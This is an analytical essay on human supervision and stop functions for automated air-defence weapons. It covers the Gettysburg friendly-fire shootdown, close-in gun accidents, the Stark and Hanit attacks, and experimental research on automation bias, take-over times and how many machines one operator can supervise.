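The fault shows a weakness in any automatic stop that acts only on a positive signal. If no "friend" message arrives, the launch goes ahead, whether the target is an enemy or the message is stuck. A safer design would also check that IFF had worked recently, for instance by confirming that the ship could still read replies from known friendly aircraft. It would warn the crew if the check failed. Blocking every launch whenever IFF failed would go too far, because at eleven failures a day it would often have left the ship defenceless.

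### Five minutes without an order

The Truman group used what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate commander announces an action and goes ahead unless a superior forbids it. This resembles the Army's decentralised control. The admiral commanding the group, or the battle watch captain acting for the admiral, could have stopped either shot with a few words.

According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. To prevent the second launch, someone on the carrier had to understand the first announcement, realise that the target was friendly and transmit an order within 40 seconds. That seems feasible for a staff that knows where its own aircraft are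 and has practised the exchange, but not for one that has to work out what is happening. Nobody gave such an order for almost five minutes, long after both missiles had finished their flights.

Eyer reports that at least one person on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough to be heard over the other traffic. According to TWZ's account of the investigation, the crew also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. After launch, obeying such a call would not have saved either jet, because only a hold-fire order could have done so.

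It remains unclear whether anyone aborted the second missile. Within days of the shootdown, Fox News reported that the Navy was examining whether the Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile "deactivated before impact". The aircrew told investigators that they manoeuvred hard, saw the rocket motor burn out and felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them.

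Those accounts fit either an abort or a miss. An SM-2 can keep steering after its motor burns out, so the burn-out does not explain why it failed to hit. The warhead passed so close without exploding that it seems someone had disabled it or its fuse had failed. If the crew ordered an abort, this would be the only known case of a modern air-defence crew saving a friendly aircraft in combat from a missile it had fired itself, and it would be odd that the Navy has not publicised it. A miss therefore seems more likely, though the redactions leave this uncertain.

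### How much to blame on the captain and on fatigue

The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available. It also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. These findings are compatible, but the first concerns the information available to the ship and the second concerns what the captain understood. The information available to a ship includes whatever is stuck in a computer or known only to a junior sailor, and Rogers too had far more of it available than he knew. If the test is what the captain knew, the main failure in both cases was in getting information to him.

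The evidence on fatigue is thin. The investigation says that physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the watch to understand events, and Business Insider reports that it names fatigue as a possible factor. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes short sleep between long shifts, but for the whole group rather than the watch specifically. Nobody has published how long the Gettysburg's watch had been awake, so the effect of fatigue can't be estimated.

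Besides the software repairs, the Navy has started 15 training initiatives since the shootdown. Shukla reports that it also tightened its firing procedures and sharply reduced flying for a time. Like the Air Force's restriction on Patriot in 2003, these measures protected aircrew but gave up some defence against the enemy.

### Whether the Navy relies more on people than the Army does

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy operate similar systems differently. On their account, the Army's reliance on automatic mode and drills biased Patriot crews towards trusting the system. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to each identification and holds them responsible for it, which favours human judgement. They treat the 2003 shootdowns as failures of the Army's approach and the Vincennes shootdown as a failure of the Navy's, in which the crew ignored correct information from the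 ship's system.

The evidence for the Navy's approach is weaker than it looks because it comes largely from a 1991 training manual. That was three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so the manual cannot show how the Navy had prepared the ship's crew. The manual does warn sailors that IFF may be faulty. But it also says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a crew that follows it will fire even while distrusting the equipment.

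Kahn and colleagues published their theory in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired, so the shootdown tests it on a case they could not have fitted it to. If the Navy's habits favour people over machines, its crews should tend to overrule good data. The Gettysburg's crew did the opposite. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators found people throughout the chain of command relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, and assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working when neither was reliable. This is much closer to what happened in Kuwait in 2003 than on the Vincennes.

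Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the Army's 2003 Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. In all these cases, a service that could have held fire shot down an aircraft that somebody nearby knew, or could have found out, was harmless.

One case cannot refute a claim about a whole navy, and the Navy of 2024 may differ from that of 1988. The services are also hard to compare because Patriot crews were mainly expecting ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion, and because a ship has room for a larger team than a van. Neither service publishes how many tracks its crews judge correctly, so nobody can tell which makes fewer mistakes.

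Organisation clearly mattered, but in a more ordinary way than the theory proposes. The Patriot battery in Kuwait lacked its communications equipment, and the Gettysburg lacked the plan, practice with the carrier and, for some hours, the data link. Shukla makes the same comparison. Both crews had to judge a returning aircraft without knowing that one was due. A current list of aircraft still flying would have helped them much more than their services' general attitudes to automation.

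The Gettysburg case also raises doubts about the Army's remedy of adding people. A larger team can catch an error only if a member who recognizes it speaks up in time and the person in command hears the objection. If each of five watchstanders had an independent 30% chance of raising an effective objection, at least one would do so 83% of the time. But watchstanders who see the same screen, receive the same briefing and all believe that every jet has landed do not make errors independently, so the team's actual chance could be close to one person's 30%.

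### Shots that somebody stopped

Very few accounts describe an order that prevented a wrong shot. The clearest comes from the Falklands War, before Aegis entered service. In his memoir *One Hundred Days* (1992), Admiral Sandy Woodward recalls a large aircraft approaching the British fleet in April 1982, as Argentine reconnaissance jets had done on earlier days. His ships were ready to fire. Woodward asked whether the aircraft could be on an airline route, and his staff found that it was on a line between South Africa and Brazil. He ordered weapons tight, and the aircraft turned out to be a Brazilian airliner.

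Woodward held the same position in his fleet as the admiral on the Truman and had the same power to forbid a shot. The outcomes differed because Woodward asked a specific question before launch that someone could answer with a chart. This is a single case, and the account is Woodward's own and favorable to him, but it shows that a senior officer's veto can work when the officer is already paying attention to the track.

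In a second example, the crew of the frigate Sides was watching Flight 655 at the same time as the Vincennes and judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch. They correctly held fire under similar pressure, although the Sides was not in the middle of the gunboat fight. Their decision saved nobody, because the Vincennes fired anyway, and the public knows about it only because the shootdown was investigated.

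A third possible case occurred on the Gettysburg. The ship targeted three friendly aircraft that night, fired at two of them and hit one. The reason it did not fire at the third is missing from the public accounts. A sailor may have objected, a superior may have intervened, or the crew may have realized by then that it had fired on friendly aircraft. In its first statement, Central Command mentioned only the jet that the ship had hit.

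Near misses can also be mistaken for successful stops. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea, and Business Insider attributes the drone's survival to a technical malfunction of the ship's radar. A count of surviving friendly aircraft would include this drone, although no one had stopped the attack. Conversely, CSIS lists the 2017 Aegis test as a failure, although the interceptor's self-destruct function worked.

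Few successes are recorded, partly because, as with Patriot, nobody investigates them. A crew that holds fire may never learn whether the object was friendly, and a crew that aborts a missile has to admit that it fired at the wrong target. Armed forces also have a legitimate reason to keep such cases secret, since an enemy could learn from them what makes a crew hesitate.

Without waiting for another accident, a navy could find out how often its crews catch their mistakes. Aegis ships record data on the objects they track, as the Vincennes's tapes show. Analysts could search these recordings for every object that a crew labelled hostile and later relabelled friendly, and note how many seconds each correction took.

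## Accidents with rapid-fire guns, and the cost of leaving them off

Officers ordered the shots from both Aegis cruisers, but a close-in gun, a warship's last defence against missiles, can fire without an order. Such guns have hit friendly ships and aircraft, so captains have good reason to keep them from firing automatically. But missiles have hit ships whose crews had left their defences on standby or off.

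### How the guns search, fire and stop

Phalanx, the American close-in gun, has separate search and tracking radars on the same mount as the gun. *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, on the Pentagon's Gulf War website GulfLINK, lists the steps the gun performs automatically, from search and threat evaluation to firing, kill assessment and cease fire. The computer assesses threats mainly by how they move relative to the ship, and the gun does not send IFF challenges of its own. While the gun fires, the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2017) gives a magazine of 1,550 rounds and a top rate of 4,500 a minute, so continuous fire at that rate would empty the magazine in about 21 seconds.

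A burst therefore normally ends when the computer calculates that the target is no longer a threat. The crew's control over the gun depends on the mode. On standby, the gun has power but cannot engage anything. In manual mode, it finds and tracks a target and recommends firing, but a sailor has to fire the gun. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless a sailor stops it from firing or breaks off the engagement, usually from a panel in the combat information centre.

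The Oerlikon GDF is a towed, twin-barrelled gun that armies use against aircraft and sometimes ground targets. South Africa's defence minister explained its two modes in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). In electric mode, the barrels move by themselves within boundaries the crew has entered into a computer. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrels in place.

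### Three accidents with Phalanx

The accident aboard USS Iwo Jima in October 1989 is the least well documented. In the account usually given, the Phalanx gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone during an exercise, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer. The second burst suggests that the gun was in automatic mode, since a sailor would have had little reason to shoot at a falling drone. A sailor could have held the gun's fire after the first hit, but would have had only a moment to do so, and there is no sign that anyone did.

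The gun's mode is clearer in the second case. On 25 February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions in Kuwait when a British destroyer saw smoke ashore and warned of a missile. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes what followed. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. The chaff drifted down between the Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett, whose Phalanx gun was already in automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and some rounds hit the Missouri.

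The Jarrett's crew could have held fire or returned the gun to standby, but they had just heard that a missile was coming, so they expected the gun to fire. To stop it, they would have had to realise that the target was chaff and that the battleship lay behind it, and then act during the burst. A block on firing towards the Missouri would not have depended on the crew realising this. But a fixed stop on the mount could not provide such a block, because ships change position constantly. The gun's computer would need the current position of every friendly ship, and a real missile could come through the blocked sector.

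The third accident happened on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, when the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for it. Both aviators ejected, and the Yūgiri rescued them. A Japanese navy official first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Four months later, Japanese investigators blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain, according to the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Accounts usually describe the error as an order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. It is uncertain whether that order put the gun in automatic mode or fired it manually.

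The safeguard in this case was to wait before letting the gun fire. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* puts the target 5.5 to 6 km behind the aircraft, which was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 m/s. The target would therefore have reached any given point 31 to 34 seconds after the A-6. If the crew had kept the gun from firing until half a minute after the aircraft passed, the aircraft would have been more than 5 km away, about the limit of the gun's range. After the order was given, anyone who saw the gun following the aircraft had perhaps a second or two to stop the gun.

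### The runaway gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 a South African air-defence battery was firing at ground targets at the army's training centre at Lohatlha, using live ammunition for the first time in that exercise. Eight Oerlikon guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. According to the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, the gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

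All eight guns at Lohatlha were reportedly in manual mode with their barrels clamped. If so, no computer was selecting targets, although people often cite the accident as a case of a robot weapon running amok. The accident is still relevant because it shows what can defeat a stop function on a gun that also has an automatic mode.

In January 2008 the board of inquiry reported a mechanical cause. The connection between a selector lever for the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, according to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008). The board found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it. The board and the police both ruled out a software fault and human negligence, according to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008).

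The sheared pins are strong evidence of a maintenance problem but do not fully explain the accident. If faulty guns were spread at random through the army, a row of eight would include at least one about 87% of the time. But two days earlier, another battery had fired between 500 and 800 rounds from each of eight guns without one running away. A sheared pin alone was therefore probably not enough to cause the accident, and the jam or the repair may have contributed.

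The theory of a computer fault came mainly from Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on two upgrades of South Africa's air-defence artillery. Young told ITWeb about seeing a gun "go out of control several times" during trials in the 1990s, when it knocked down the steel poles testers had put up to restrain it. Young had also heard that Oerlikon had warned that this model was not designed for fully automatic control. Young's account is useful evidence that the upgraded guns could go out of control, but it does not show that software moved a gun in manual mode.

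A third explanation, from Jim O'Halloran of Jane's, a publisher of military reference books, is that a jammed shell might have gone off in the breech and ignited other ammunition, which could have sent the turret spinning. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quotes him as saying "it is not a robot gone out of control". He said this a week after the accident, before investigators had reported on the pins.

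Even the length of the burst is uncertain. Lekota stated that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, and the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he told parliament it took an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht reports eight shells in two seconds. At the Oerlikon's nominal rate, a single barrel needs about two seconds to fire 15 to 20 rounds, so the eighth of a second is surely a mistake. A press report from the first day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), describes a much longer burst, in which the gun sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty while an officer tried and failed to stop it.

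If the burst lasted two seconds, nobody had time to press a stop button, but if the gun emptied its magazines, the officer had perhaps a quarter of a minute and the stop failed for some other reason. The minister's account deserves more weight because it came several days later and drew on the army's own reports. The full findings, which Lekota had promised to publish, might settle the matter. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* shows an opposition party still demanding the report under Lekota's successor, who had confirmed that it was complete.

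### Why an electronic stop may fail

An electronic stop does nothing if its command has to pass through a broken link, such as one between a control and the gearbox. A switch that cuts power to the firing mechanism avoids that link and might have ended the burst at Lohatlha if there had been enough time. But it would not have helped if O'Halloran was right, because a shell that explodes from heat or damage needs no firing signal.

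A physical end-stop, a block that keeps the mount from turning past a set angle, does not depend on a signal. Young told Engelbrecht that end-stops would have kept the gun from swinging out of its arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power, but that they were apparently not in place. If so, the soldiers on the left had less protection than the choice of manual mode suggests. Manual mode kept the computer from moving the barrels, but it also removed the computer's limits on the gun's movement and left the clamp and gearing to hold the gun. Switching off automation makes a weapon safer only if whatever replaces it is sound. An inspector with the mount open was more likely to find a sheared pin than a gunner at the controls was.

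### USS Stark

On 17 May 1987 the frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf when an Iraqi fighter approached. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and Iraqi aircraft regularly flew over the Gulf to attack shipping. The watch tracked the aircraft but expected it to pass by. At about 21:05 it turned towards the ship, but nobody noticed until it fired the first of two missiles at about 21:07. Both hit at about 21:09, and 37 sailors died.

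The formal inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released under freedom-of-information law, found that Phalanx was on standby throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the officer in charge. Nobody switched the gun out of standby, even to manual mode, and the ship fired nothing. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said the gun was normally in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

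That was a reasonable fear, as the Yūgiri accident later showed, but it justified only manual mode, not standby. Sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* said that even in manual mode the radar should have sounded an alarm in time for the crew to fire. In standby, the ship probably lost both that warning and the automatic shot. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis, the sailor watching for enemy radar signals had also silenced a separate missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other work.

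It is uncertain how many of the 37 would have lived if the gun had been on. A badly connected wire had made the gun intermittently fail one of its system tests, and the crew had not fired it since March. The missiles also came in near the edge of the arc it could cover, and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot. Even so, the Navy's investigators concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

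Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi fighter approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned towards the ship, and the crew fired nothing. These steps left the Coontz much better prepared for a hostile aircraft than the Stark was, with little added danger to a harmless one.

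### INS Hanit

The Israeli corvette Hanit was about ten miles off Lebanon on 14 July 2006 when Hezbollah fired two missiles from the shore. One hit the stern and killed four sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) lists 64 Barak anti-missile missiles and a Phalanx gun among the ship's defences.

According to Greenberg, in *Inquiry*, the navy first said it had left the automatic interception system off because so many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. Katz, in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*, identifies the system as Barak. A later investigation found that the decision was less deliberate than the navy's account implies. An officer had switched off some of the defences about an hour before the attack without telling the ship's commander, according to Greenberg, in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. Less is known about the Phalanx, though according to a forum post on StrategyPage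 it was working and on standby.

The head of the navy, David Ben-Bashat, argued that the missile would have hit even with everything switched on, because two other Israeli ships had detected it and taken it for an Israeli aircraft. This is persuasive if the Hanit's crew had to approve the shot, since they would probably have made the same mistake, but much weaker if Barak could fire automatically, without anyone identifying the target first. However, the other ships' mistake also gave the navy reason to fear that an automatic system would take an Israeli jet for a missile.

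Turning off the Hanit's defence did more harm because the decision was kept from the ship's commander. A commander who knew could have ordered the defence back on when the situation changed, or kept the ship farther from shore. A rule that lets people deactivate a weapon should therefore also specify who may do so and require a clear display that the weapon is off.

### When standby is worth the risk

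The three Phalanx accidents killed one person, while 41 sailors died on the Stark and the Hanit. These figures do not show that guns are safer switched on, because nobody has published how many hours ships spend in each mode, and some of the 41 might have died anyway. A general policy of standby would not have prevented the accidents, because the guns had to be ready to fire for an exercise or a reported missile.

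A rough calculation shows what a captain has to weigh. Counting only deaths, standby is the safer choice during a watch if

a × r × k × D < f × d

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Chance of a missile attack during the watch |
| r | Chance that the crew fails to switch the gun on in time |
| k | Chance that the gun would have stopped the missile |
| D | Deaths if the missile hits |
| f | Chance that the gun, left in automatic, shoots down a friendly aircraft |
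| d | Deaths if it does |

Suppose a missile hit kills 37 people, a mistaken shot kills two, and the gun stops half of all missiles. If the crew fails to switch the gun on in half of attacks, standby is safer only when a mistaken shot is at least 4.6 times as likely as an attack. If the crew fails one time in ten, standby is safer once a mistaken shot is about as likely as an attack. The gun's success rate and the crew's failure rate are invented, and the case for standby would be stronger if the mistaken shot hit a friendly helicopter with a dozen people aboard.

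Both captains' superiors had reason to think that a was close to zero. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended Brindel partly by arguing that nobody had attacked an American warship in all the Navy's years of patrolling the Gulf. Israeli naval officers had considered a missile attack "imaginary and unfounded". When a is that low, standby looks sensible even for a slow crew, so the mistake was more in underestimating the threat than in preferring caution.

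Crews can lower r by practising. Switching a gun on in time requires much the same steps as stopping one. The Stark's crew had about four minutes after the fighter turned, but let two pass before taking the first step. When Iraq fired a real missile at the Missouri, earlier on the day that the Jarrett hit the ship, the Missouri's crew switched all four of its Phalanxes from standby to automatic in time. The guns did not fire, and a British destroyer shot the missile down.

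Engineers can also lower f without switching anything off. The Los Angeles Times reported that, in 1987, industry sources told the Associated Press that the crew could program Phalanx to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket. A minimum speed of 220 m/s would have excluded the A-6 that the Yūgiri shot down and still covered an Exocet, which flies at about 270 m/s. This limit would not protect a friendly jet flying as fast as the missile.

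## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

The people supervising a weapon matter more when it is left switched on. To stop an engagement, they have to notice a problem, judge that the machine is wrong and act in time, and there is experimental evidence on all three steps. Experimenters plant errors in a simulated task, then record how many the participants find and how long each correction takes. Unlike accident investigators, they can therefore count both the mistakes people catch and the ones they miss.

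### Noticing a rare problem

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators could monitor a screen effectively. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reported each double step. They missed about a sixth of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Because most of it happens early, replacing operators every four or six hours does little to prevent it.

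People generally miss more signals when signals are rare. Mackworth's participants had to find about two dozen an hour, whereas a Patriot crew may go weeks without seeing a false missile track.

Fatigue affects confidence as well as attention. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study, had people look for undersea threats with and without software that marked possible targets. The software did not improve alert participants' detection or classification of threats, though detection with the software did not get worse when they were tired. But tired participants were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, mainly because they became more confident in their false alarms. An officer who mistakes a friendly jet for a missile has made a false alarm, and the more confident the officer is, the less reason he or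 she sees to check the track again or abort the shot.

Supervising several machines at once creates further delays. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes an experiment in which 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Each did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The researchers divided the time that drones spent in difficulty into three parts.

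| What the drone was waiting for | Average wait |
|---|---|
| The operator to notice the problem | 264 seconds |
| The operator to finish with another drone | 35 seconds |
| The operator to solve the problem and send a command | 82 seconds |

These seem to be totals for a whole session, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the times in seconds do not apply to a real mission. The proportions are more useful. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. A better stop button would have shortened only part of the remaining waiting time. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator was not acting on it or on anything else, so operators may have spent some of that time thinking, but probably not most of it.

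### Judging the machine's advice

Someone who has noticed a track still has to decide whether the computer's label is right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this kind of decision on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one by the shape of its wings and tail, with parts of the picture hidden. After they answered, either an AI system or a human analyst offered advice, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

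Familiarity with AI affected how often people followed its advice. Among those who received AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people become overconfident about a technology when they know a little about it, then learn its limits as they learn more.

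This is better evidence about reliance than about automation bias, because changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, the average participant got 2.65 aircraft right out of five. Guessing would have produced 2.5, so the typical participant had good reason to accept advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with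 wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8% and 18%.

Cadets made this error about half as often, but the cause is uncertain. They knew more about AI than the civilians, had military training and were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right against 52%. The difference in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets were also volunteers and took part three years after the civilians, when far more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

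They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% is probably much too high. The number of rounds analysed is about what it would be if they had included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

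Professionals can do much worse when an automated system gives them wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

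The timing of the advice may explain part of the gap between the radiologists and the cadets. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the radiologists seem to have seen the suggestion along with the image. Patriot and Aegis operators are in the radiologists' position, because the computer's label usually appears with the track. The task matters too, since the cadets could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft shapes.

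Other research has found people too reluctant to follow a machine. In a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), a researcher who ran an experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The essay argues that people often claim, without evidence, that automation bias affects military targeting. The Australian Army Research Centre reports on simulations in which participants had to decide whether to shoot, and suggests that some people may not consider the AI's advice at all.

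The essay is right that automation bias is not inevitable, but general distrust of machines would not make stops reliable either. More distrust might have saved the Tornado in 2003, but the crew of the Vincennes needed to trust their computer more, because it had the correct altitude. Operators have to tell good output from bad, and the average rate at which they accept output does not measure that ability.

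### Taking over in time

Most research on how quickly people take over from automation concerns cars. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to resume control, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they heard or felt an alarm, and when they had already practised a takeover. They were slower when holding a phone or tablet.

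The earlier assumption that a person takes three seconds to stop a rapid-fire gun is therefore reasonable if that person has an alarm and nothing else to do. Without an alarm, the person also needs time to notice the problem, which was the largest delay in the drone experiment.

There are other reasons to treat 2.7 seconds as a minimum for weapons. Researchers usually measure the time until the driver first brakes or steers, whether or not that was the right response. A driver can also see the road, and braking is often safe even before the driver has identified the hazard. The tactical director of a missile battery sees a symbol, and holding fire is dangerous if the symbol represents a real missile. A driver can brake without permission, whereas a sailor who recognises a friendly jet may have to convince a captain.

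Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators have about 15 seconds to veto a Patriot shot in automatic mode. That is ample time to press a button after an alarm, but they consider it too short to identify a false target or establish by other means whether an aircraft is friendly, as the crews of 2003 needed to do.

The driving studies are most useful for comparing designs. Practice at taking over and alarms that people can hear or feel should help a weapon's crew too, even if they save a different number of seconds.

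### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can handle. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave an early formula for it, based on how long a robot can work alone and how long each intervention takes. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a machine spends waiting for attention:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

| Term | Meaning |
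|---|---|
| FO | Fan-out, the largest number of machines one person can handle |
| NT | Neglect time, how long a machine can be left alone |
| IT | Interaction time, how long each intervention takes |
| WT | Wait time, how long a machine waits before the person attends to it |

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention. If no drone has to wait, one operator can handle 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones. If each drone waits 15 seconds for attention, the number falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

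Even the figure of five drones assumes that nothing unexpected happens. Each drone needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75-second cycle, so five keep the operator busy all the time. If one drone starts to attack the wrong target, the operator will be in the middle of another task, with an average of 7.5 seconds left to finish it. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard the limit is three drones, since three keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four would raise this to 80%.

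In one experiment, including the measured waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Only three people used each display, so these percentages are rough.

Missiles that operators can redirect in flight raise the same problem. The Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile allows this, while older Tomahawks did not. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tactical Tomahawks in a simulator. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. They note that air traffic studies also found a decline beyond 16 aircraft.

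Supervisors usually have other work to do. An operator on a warship, for example, also has to follow radio circuits. Using the same kind of simulator, Cummings found that answering instant messages made people worse at supervising the missiles.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared simulator studies by how much the computer did. In all of them, the computer kept the vehicles in stable flight.

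| What the person still did | Most vehicles one person handled |
|---|---|
| Planned routes and ran sensors without help | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot for navigation or automatic alerts | 2 |
| Supervised routes and attacks, mostly by approving the computer's proposals | 4 to 5 |
| Set goals and supervised attacks, while the weapons navigated by themselves | 8 to 12 |

By the review's classification, operators in the study with 12 Tomahawk missiles had given up navigation but still approved the computer's proposals. A force with many vehicles could therefore automate flying and route-finding heavily and still have a person approve each attack, at least when attacks are infrequent.

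"Handled" is also a weak standard, because experts generally judged by observation whether an operator's performance was acceptable. An operator could be judged to have handled 12 missiles well and still have missed the only one heading for a hospital.

More recent work suggests that the older formulas are too generous. In an experiment reported in *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), the two most common formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. This matters for weapons because an operator who misjudges how long a drone can work alone will check it too rarely or more often than necessary.

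Experiments with swarms have put the most machines under one person. In exercises for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University found that one commander could direct more than 100 air and ground robots, though the commander was sometimes overloaded. The commander mostly gave orders to groups, such as to surround a building, and the robots divided the tasks among themselves. The exercises don't show that a commander would notice one robot going wrong, and this commander coped with so many by not thinking about them individually.

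### Approval, veto and what the screen shows

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of ten levels of automation, which researchers still use. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without consulting anyone. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a time limit. Although these levels are adjacent, only the level 6 system acts when nobody responds.

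Experiments do not show that requiring a person's approval is always better than giving them a veto, or the reverse. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report studies by Heath Ruff and colleagues in which people controlled up to four drones. People who had to approve the system's actions understood the situation better, scored higher and trusted the system more than those with a veto. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people with a veto had 30 seconds to stop the computer from arming or firing, and they had the smallest loss of predicted capacity, 36%. Workload probably explains the difference, because approving every step keeps people involved but the requests pile up when there is a lot to do.

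Operators can also come to approve proposals out of habit. In one study in the review, operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and as a result the drones attacked more things that were not targets.

A display designed to help operators can distract them from problems. One of Cummings and Mitchell's displays highlighted periods when the operator would soon be busy and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became preoccupied with perfecting the schedule, and when they had a lot of replanning to do, they took longer to notice problems than the veto group did. An air-defence display that kept suggesting better ways to allocate interceptors might similarly distract a crew from checking whether the target is real.

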